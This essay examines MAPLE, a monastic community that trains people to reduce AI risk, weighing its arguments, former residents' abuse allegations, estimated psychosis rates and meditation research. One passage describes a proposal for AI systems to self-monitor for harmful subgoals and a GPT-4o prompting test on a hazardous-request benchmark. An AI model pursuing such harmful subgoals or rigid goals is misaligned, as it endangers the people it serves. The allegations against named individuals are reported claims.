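In an invented example, she puts the chance of catastrophe at 20 per cent if both companies race and 5 per cent if both slow down. But she controls only her own company, so she has to estimate the risk if it slows down alone. If she thinks her company is the more careful one, she may expect the risk to rise to 25 per cent once the rival has no close competitor, and she will then keep racing for unselfish reasons. If she thinks the rival would move more slowly without a close competitor, she may expect the risk to fall to 15 per cent, and she will slow down.

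She cannot learn from meditation which estimate is right, because that depends on how the rival behaves. But her training may have changed how she would respond if the rival offered to stop. She would now accept, whereas she might have kept racing when she wanted to win. Two leaders like her could also reach an agreement that two ambitious ones could not, as long as each could check that the other was keeping to it.

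The other difference is in how she makes the estimate. She keeps racing because she believes her own company is the careful one, which is what a vain person would like to believe. The heads of several companies can all believe this, though at most one of them can be right. If monastic training weakens flattering beliefs about oneself, it could be most valuable here, and this seems to be the best argument for MAPLE's approach. The argument depends only on having a few honest people in the right jobs, not on a new religion or direct perception of goodness.

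Even then, she may not keep the job. Investors and directors can replace a leader who slows down, and they will probably choose someone more willing to race. Her wisdom would help most if a law or treaty bound her competitors too. Making that work would depend at least as much on officials who know how to inspect a data centre as on her.

### What high stakes can excuse

Herschel argues that when the trade-offs are steep, people should be more willing to accept some harm, especially if it is modest. Special forces training traumatises soldiers, but few people think that makes it always unacceptable. Former residents say MAPLE's training has harmed people too, though Goldenberg calls the harsh criticisms "spurious or confused".

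One commenter called this reasoning "Pascal's abuser", after Pascal's mugging, a thought experiment in which a stranger demands a wallet and promises a reward so large that even a tiny chance of receiving it seems to justify handing the wallet over. With about eight billion people alive, a scheme with one chance in a hundred million of saving everyone would save 80 lives on average. That is more people than live at MAPLE, so the scheme would seem to excuse almost anything done to them. But any group could make the same claim about itself, and nobody could tell whether its chance of success was one in a hundred million or zero.

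The calculation also leaves out part of the harm. Another commenter noted that the people at risk are the ones who want to save the world, so the same logic should make everyone especially careful with them. If harsh training burned out one researcher who would otherwise have reduced the danger by one part in a hundred million, that loss would cancel the gain.

Herschel conceded that this might be a flaw in the explanation, and suggested instead that joining MAPLE could be like founding a startup or training as a classical musician, where a few people succeed enormously but the most common outcome is burnout and some psychological damage. Adults can choose that, but Herschel also said that MAPLE does not tell people about the damage, while elsewhere crediting it with being careful about informed consent. Those statements are hard to reconcile, since people can't consent to the most likely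 outcome if they haven't been told about it.

The commenter who doubted the value of saints suggested a gentler version of MAPLE, which would recruit people who had always thought about joining a monastery and also happened to care about existential risk. Its members would be under less pressure, and harm to any of them would cause more alarm because nobody could justify it by pointing to the mission. MAPLE would lose some of its urgency, but it could still produce a wiser lab leader.

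### Checking the claims

The former AI fellow thought MAPLE's approach was valuable because it has little in common with other alignment work, and so might succeed where that work fails. But the fellow also wanted tests that could prove the approach wrong, particularly its claim that facts and values are not separate.

MAPLE has tended to offer experience instead. When a sceptic asked a resident whether MAPLE had a real advantage over all the moral philosophers of the past, the resident claimed one over "pretty much all of Western philosophy" and invited the sceptic to visit, saying the advantage was easier to show than to tell. The sceptic agreed that Eastern thought has insights the West has missed, but argued that what is good depends partly on material circumstances, which now change too fast for old answers to keep up. The resident accepted that this made the task harder, but said that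 the answers have long existed and that the open question is whether people can teach them to technology.

A visit is a poor test of a claim like this because a few weeks of silence and short sleep could make many worldviews feel true. MAPLE could test it better by stating in advance what the people it trains would do differently in a job at an AI company, such as reporting a problem that colleagues preferred to ignore, and then checking whether they did.

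### Other Buddhist responses to AI

Some researchers hope to put contemplative principles directly into machines without first training wiser people. In *Contemplative Wisdom for Superalignment*, Laukkonen, Inglis and colleagues (2025) share MAPLE's premise that contemplative traditions have worked for millennia on a human version of the alignment problem. They propose that scientists find out how meditation changes the mind and that engineers build the same mechanisms into AI systems.

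They choose four principles. Mindfulness would let a system monitor itself and notice when it had developed a harmful subgoal. Emptiness is the Buddhist teaching that concepts and goals are only approximate and depend on context, and it would stop the system from pursuing any goal too rigidly. Non-duality would soften the boundary between the system and others, giving it less reason to treat them as opponents. Boundless care would make it want to reduce suffering everywhere. The principles depend on one another. A system that held all its goals lightly might also hold its concern for people lightly, unless that concern was very strong.

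In a small test, Laukkonen and colleagues also prompted GPT-4o, an OpenAI model since overtaken by newer ones, to reflect on the principles before responding to AILuminate, a benchmark of hazardous requests. Its performance improved, particularly when they combined the principles. Answering dangerous questions better falls well short of the intrinsic morality they hope for, and a prompt does not change what a model has learned. But other researchers can repeat the test, and a company could adopt the method without falling behind its rivals, as the imaginary lab leader would by slowing down.

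The Buddhism & AI Initiative works with people but does not depend on anyone's awakening. Chris Scammell, a former chief operating officer of the AI company Conjecture, announced it with four colleagues, including a scholar of Asia and a Buddhist chaplain. The Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on risks from AI, supported the initiative. Scammell and his colleagues want Buddhists to help answer questions about minds and ethics, help with peacemaking, and offer practices that keep people steady as AI changes society. By the announcement, they had spoken to more than fifty Buddhist leaders, AI professionals and others.

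Scammell compares Buddhism with the Catholic Church, which is much better prepared to join debates about governing AI. The world's roughly 600 million Buddhists have no central authority, and about half of them live in China, whose cooperation any AI treaty would need. If even a small part of the Buddhist population there took up the issue, it would have a reach that MAPLE's thirty people in Vermont could not match. MAPLE has instead chosen to design a new religion, which it must first persuade people to join.

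The Mind and Life Dialogues, an older forum that brings Buddhist contemplatives together with Western scientists, took up minds, AI and ethics in October 2025 at the Dalai Lama's library in Dharamsala. In *Reflecting on "AI" in the Himalayan foothills*, Emily describes being one of 20 faculty there. She was writing for a newsletter that challenges hype about AI, so the organisers evidently did not require their guests to believe that superintelligence is coming.

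### The press in November 2026

MAPLE reached a far larger audience in November 2026, when The New Yorker published a long profile of it. Some of the first writers to respond had no connection to AI safety.

Mac Ghlionn (2026) objected to MAPLE on religious grounds in *Silicon Valley's latest cult is a wake-up call for Christians*, published in the conservative American outlet The Blaze. He addressed readers who do not want an "enlightened" AI to become their god, and described MAPLE as part of the vanguard of a new kind of religion that uses technology to address humanity's deepest questions. Secular critics mostly ask whether MAPLE's plan would work, but a Christian has reason to object even if it would, because a machine that guides people's lives as a spiritual authority could take a place that belongs to God.

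This is a practical problem for MAPLE as well as a theological one. Many Christians distrust the AI companies and might support a campaign to slow them down, but they are much less likely to support one that calls the whole solution religious and offers a religion other than their own.

The Greek magazine LiFO was more ambivalent. Its *Μια σέχτα στην Αμερική θέλει να σώσει την ανθρωπότητα από το AI* ("A sect in America wants to save humanity from AI", 2026) reported that Forall aspires to "conquer" Silicon Valley and that his warning about a threat to human consciousness had gone viral. But in a photo caption, LiFO called him one of the most important guides in cultivating an "awakened" leadership for the challenges of the age, which is close to what MAPLE hopes to be.

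## Does the training produce wiser people? Residents' accounts and studies of meditation

Some of the people who now warn others away from MAPLE also say it did them good. Kyle Hubbard, the former resident who described what Forall taught in private about AI, trained there for about three and a half years. In July 2026 he published a long letter arguing that MAPLE is a high-control group, meaning one that governs its members' behaviour, information, thoughts and emotions. In the same letter he calls going to MAPLE the best decision he ever made, and leaving the second best. He writes that many residents became calmer, more focused and physically healthier, that people overcame old addictions, and that he made friends for life.

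A former director of admissions says his time at MAPLE improved his life and relationships, though he advises most people not to go. In *Briefly on MAPLE, and the broader community*, Herschel estimates that the training traumatises nearly everyone at least a little, but that most people arrive already traumatised and leave about as badly off as before, or slightly better.

The gains are believable, especially because critics report them, but they cover only part of what MAPLE promises. Someone who can concentrate all day and do chores without inner resistance will get more done, whatever the work is for. Hubbard, for example, says that during his first year he helped the organisation protect itself in a dispute and thought he was doing a delicate job well. He now believes the way he did it harmed someone.

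People's accounts of MAPLE also depend on when they give them. In January 2022, Hubbard wrote to the board to defend Forall within hours of finishing a retreat, and he now deeply regrets it. In *What is MAPLE to me?*, a resident wrote with apparent sincerity of being willing to give the community several more years just for "the mark it leaves on the lives of those who pass through". MAPLE's blog also carries 167 short stories by residents about moments of insight with Forall. Hubbard says residents sometimes write them in compulsory sessions and that Forall edits every one, so while they show how MAPLE wants its training to look, they are poor evidence of how it usually goes.

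### What Hubbard alleges

Most of Hubbard's allegations concern Forall's power and how he uses it. Hubbard quotes Forall as telling the community, "This is a dictatorship, and I'm the dictator." When residents objected to the new focus on AI in 2023, Forall reportedly compared them to McDonald's staff, who don't get to ask whether it should be a restaurant, and said, "You flip the burgers or you quit." Hubbard also describes sudden shouting, mockery and public shaming. After one tired resident's head began to nod during a talk, he says, Forall made everyone look at his face for the remaining ninety minutes, and had them all stand up and sit down about twenty times because somebody had looked away. By Hubbard's account, most residents slept about six hours a night, and about five on retreat.

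During an earlier dispute, a defender of MAPLE described its governance differently. The defender said that the head teacher, the executive director and the holder of the "love role" shared decisions, and had seen them keep one another in check, but thought the board could be more active. Both descriptions may have been fair at different times, since Hubbard himself says that control at MAPLE has tightened over the years.

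Hubbard says surveillance has increased since he left. In its autumn 2025 quarterly report, MAPLE described building a "benevolent surveillance system". Hubbard says the system times how long residents take to do their chores and posts the results, and that a microphone records their private interviews with Forall. MAPLE says the microphone lets residents receive the recordings by email without having to bring their own device. Some residents probably like that, but students are less likely to voice doubts about a teacher when the teacher is recording them.

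Forall also reportedly scores residents for trustworthiness, which affects who gets leadership roles and the long solitary retreats that many of them want. One of the criteria is whether they trust their teacher, so the score can't be used to tell whether the training has made a resident wiser or more loyal.

Hubbard says that Forall describes people who leave with complaints as traitors or as lacking integrity, and that the remaining residents then stop talking to them. He says that when one resident of several years offered to stay for some weeks to hand over their work, the leadership told them to leave within 24 hours. Hubbard left in 2023 in a group of seven, by his count, that included the executive director. In two stories on MAPLE's blog, a student remarks that many people have left, and Forall answers that it was only one or two. He may have been counting only those who left over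 a particular dispute. But a resident can easily see how many people have moved out, and in both stories the student concludes that Forall was right.

Hubbard spoke at length with dozens of former residents and recorded good things as well as bad. But he is not a neutral observer. Friends, including two people who help run LessWrong, covered his living costs while he wrote, and he says his views were settled by then.

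### Two reports that MAPLE received

By Hubbard's account, MAPLE has twice had a chance to learn from written reports about harm to its students.

In January 2022, after public criticism, Forall asked a resident trained as a therapist to interview former trainees. The eleven who took part described powerful retreats, deep practice and close friendships. They also described severe distress over Forall's teaching on the collapse of society, his extreme volatility, and pressure that led to panic attacks and hospital visits. According to the interviewer's report, leaders tended to treat complaints as projections of the complainer's mind. The interviewer proposed exit interviews, better ways to give feedback and a board to hold leaders accountable. Hubbard says that Forall never replied to the interviewer and told the community months later that the report "lacked clarity".

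Former members sent the board a second report in 2023. It was about fifty pages long and contained testimony from more than a dozen people, including former leaders and two of MAPLE's co-founders. Two board members resigned, and two of Forall's former students replaced them. Hubbard says that Forall called the person who compiled the report "malevolent".

Accounts from eleven volunteers and about a dozen critics can't show how often the training harms people, and the two groups may overlap. The 2022 report is harder to dismiss because Forall chose the interviewer and its proposals were mild. Exit interviews, for example, would have taken little money or effort. A monastery needs to hear from people who left to learn whether its training works. By this account, MAPLE heard from them but did very little in response.

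### Five cases of psychosis

In his letter, Hubbard estimates that 14 per cent of residents develop psychosis, a state in which someone loses touch with reality. He knows of five residents over about five years who he believes had some form of it, during their training or afterwards, and he divides that number by about 35 residents. For comparison, he says about 3 per cent of American adults have psychosis at some point in their lives.

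Thirty-five seems too small a denominator, because it is roughly how many people lived at MAPLE at its peak, and residents came and went. Hubbard also writes that many hundreds of people have spent months or years there since it began more than fifteen years ago. If that means 450 people in fifteen years, then about 150 passed through every five years, and five cases among them would be a rate of 3.3 per cent, which would make MAPLE look ordinary.

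But the national figure covers a whole lifetime, and most residents stay for a year or two. If everyone in the 3 per cent fell ill between the ages of 20 and 40, which exaggerates the normal risk for people of residents' age, the rate would be 0.15 per cent a year. Thirty-five people living at MAPLE for five years add up to 175 years of residence, however often the individuals change. Hubbard also counts cases in the aftermath, so adding one year after departure for each of the 150 brings the total to 325 years. At the normal rate, about half a case would occur in that time, so five is about ten times the expected number.

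So Hubbard's 14 per cent is probably too high, while his comparison with 3 per cent is probably too kind to MAPLE.

The excess could be smaller than it appears. MAPLE may attract people who were already at higher risk, though if residents were three times as likely as other adults to become psychotic, one or two cases would be normal and five would still be surprising. Some of the five may also not count. Hubbard isn't a clinician, says he is not certain about each case, and accepts that others would disagree about some of them. The national figure is for diagnosable disorders, and a few days of grandiose or paranoid thinking after a long retreat might not qualify. Hubbard describes two of the five as severe. With half a case expected, two or more would occur by chance a little less than one time in ten, so those two alone would be weak evidence of an excess. The count could also be too low,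 because Hubbard thinks there were probably cases he never heard about.

The answer therefore depends on facts that someone could find out. MAPLE has the names of its former residents and could pay an outside clinician to contact them all. People it accepted who never came would make a good comparison group, because they wanted the same training.

### Is MAPLE choosing the wrong people?

The former admissions director thinks MAPLE's main failure is in how it selects residents, and he accepts part of the blame because he did the selecting. In his experience, most people come because they have nowhere else to go or because they see in Forall an authority they lack in themselves, not because they are ready. He thinks the training is safe only for people with fairly secure attachment, meaning they can depend on others without constantly fearing rejection. He says it can be transformative for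 them. He attributes his own good experience to being sceptical of authority, being used to acting independently, and having many friends and mentors outside MAPLE.

He compares MAPLE with the Goenka centres, a worldwide network that runs silent retreats, usually lasting ten days. He has heard that the centres screen applicants with complicated decision trees and several phone calls. He says MAPLE's training is far more intense and its screening much less careful. The short sleep alone doesn't trouble him, because it is normal in serious Buddhist training, but he thinks it becomes a problem when combined with constant work on existential risk.

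That combination starts with the application, because MAPLE wants stewards who not only care about existential risk but "feel an urgent need to do something about it". Such urgency can be hard to tell apart from the fragility MAPLE tries to avoid, particularly in a 23-year-old who believes the world is about to end.

If the director is right, better screening would prevent a lot of harm, but MAPLE's larger claim would be weaker. A training that helps only people who are already secure, independent and well supported may refine good judgement more than produce it, and it would be little use to an anxious, driven AI researcher with few friends outside work. Selection also can't explain all the reported harm. Hubbard says he knows of several people who report being traumatised by Forall after close personal relationships with him, though they did little or none of the training.

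### Replies from inside

Serious complaints about MAPLE go back well before Hubbard's letter. In *An Open Letter to the Monastic Academy and community members*, a former participant alleged negligence and emotional, psychological and spiritual abuse over ten years. A resident replied in *Gracefully correcting uncalibrated shame*, denying the central accusation and that MAPLE had covered anything up. According to the reply, Forall promptly told the board, the community and the donors what had happened. The resident added that a person or organisation facing accusations must be able to deny false ones as well as admit true ones. That is correct, but an accused community is badly placed to judge by itself which accusations are true.

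Goldenberg defended MAPLE in a November 2026 reply to Hubbard. At the time, Goldenberg planned to leave within a few months, needed nothing more from MAPLE, and expected that defending it might make it harder to find work. Those are good reasons to believe the defence is sincere. But after living there for so long, Goldenberg also has a reason to want the place to have been worthwhile, as Hubbard once did.

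The last part of Goldenberg's essay responds to some of Hubbard's criticisms, and Goldenberg asks readers not to skip to it because it relies on the earlier argument for monastic training. This is reasonable for some criticisms, since whether a demanding schedule is excessive depends partly on its purpose. But whether MAPLE is right about the mind doesn't affect whether someone came home from a retreat unable to work, or whether Forall ignored a report he had asked for.

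Herschel thought the facts in Hubbard's letter were broadly true but objected to its framework, the BITE model of Steven Hassan, a counsellor who works with former members of cults. BITE stands for control of behaviour, information, thought and emotion. Herschel argued that anyone applying the model would condemn MAPLE's methods even if they were exactly what the situation required. The objection has some merit, because any strict monastery controls when people sleep, what they wear and what they study. Hubbard partly agrees. He has visited four other monasteries and found much of the schedule familiar, but not the mockery of tired people or the hostility to outside teachers. One reader pointed out that every group's behaviour, including that of real cults, seems reasonable from within its own view of the world.

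### Does meditation make people kinder?

Psychologists can't randomly assign people to three years with Forall, but they have run many trials of shorter meditation training. *A Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of the Effects of Meditation on Empathy, Compassion, and Prosocial Behaviors* (Luberto et al., 2018) pooled randomised trials with about 1,700 participants. Meditators scored 0.40 standard deviations higher than non-meditators on self-reports and 0.45 higher on observed behaviour, so the average meditator scored higher than about two thirds of the people who had not meditated. Most of the programmes taught compassion or loving-kindness meditation, in which people practise wishing others well.

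Kreplin, Farias and Brazil reached a more sceptical conclusion the same year in *The limited prosocial effects of meditation*. They found some improvement in compassion and empathy, but none in aggression, prejudice or people's sense of connection with others. Compassion rose only when the comparison group did nothing, or when the meditation teacher was also an author of the study. People who sign up for a compassion course know how they are supposed to feel afterwards, so the comparison group needs an equally engaging activity, which many trials don't provide.

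The type of meditation seems to matter too. *Mindfulness meditation reduces guilt and prosocial reparation* (Hafenbrack, LaPalme and Solal, 2022) reports eight experiments with more than 1,400 people in total. Breath-focused meditation reduced guilt about having wronged someone, and with it the wish to make amends. Loving-kindness meditation left people more willing to make amends than breath meditation did. Hubbard describes something similar at MAPLE, where he and others learned to turn to the breath whenever they began to distrust Forall. Feeling calmer is usually welcome, but guilt and distrust can sometimes alert people to a real problem.

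### What intensive practice can do

Longer practice has measurable benefits. *Effectiveness of traditional meditation retreats* (Khoury et al., 2017) pooled 21 studies of 2,912 people and found that retreatants did better than comparison groups by about half a standard deviation, with large improvements in anxiety, depression and stress. This fits former residents' accounts of becoming calmer. But people generally choose to go on retreat, so retreatants may have differed from the comparison groups from the start. The results could also look better than they were if some people left early or never answered the last questionnaire.

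Estimates of harm depend heavily on how researchers look for it. *Adverse events in meditation practices and meditation-based therapies* (Farias et al., 2020) reviewed 83 studies and found an overall adverse event rate of 8.3 per cent. The rate was 3.7 per cent in experiments and 33.2 per cent in observational studies. Many experimenters never ask about harm in detail, while observational studies often attract people who have something to report, so the true rate is probably between the two. Anxiety and depression were the most common problems.

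In *Incidence and Predictors of Meditation-Related Unusual Experiences and Adverse Effects* (2025), Van Dam and colleagues avoided some of this by surveying nearly 900 American meditators chosen to be representative. About 30 per cent reported an effect they found distressing, and about 9 per cent reported trouble functioning because of one. Problems were more common among people who had been on residential retreats and among those who were already distressed before they meditated. These findings support Hubbard on intensity and the admissions director on selection. Most respondents had meditated far less than MAPLE residents do. A solitary retreat there can mean ten to fourteen hours of sitting a day, with Forall as the only person to talk to.

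### From a waiting room to an AI company

*Meditation Increases Compassionate Responses to Suffering* (Condon and colleagues, 2013) describes one of the best-known experiments on meditation and kindness. Each participant sat in the last free chair in a waiting room, and then an actor came in on crutches, apparently in pain. About half of those who had taken an eight-week meditation course gave up their seat, compared with about one in six of those who had not. The study was small, but it measured what people did rather than what they said about themselves.

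Everyone in that room knew what the kind thing to do was. People deciding whether to train or release an AI system often don't, and the people a mistake would hurt aren't in front of them. None of these studies followed people making such decisions. Residents' accounts can't show whether the training improves those decisions either, since a resident who feels clearer after three years can't know what they would have decided at an AI company without it.

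MAPLE's approach looks most promising if meditation weakens flattering beliefs about oneself, such as an AI company leader's belief that hers is the careful company. Gebauer and colleagues tested this in *Mind-Body Practices and the Self* (2018), following 162 people over four weeks of meditation. Participants rated themselves more favourably when they had just been meditating. Years under a harsh teacher might have the opposite effect, and a Buddhist would say that four weeks is hardly a beginning. But if a short retreat raised a leader's opinion of her own judgement, she might race harder than before.
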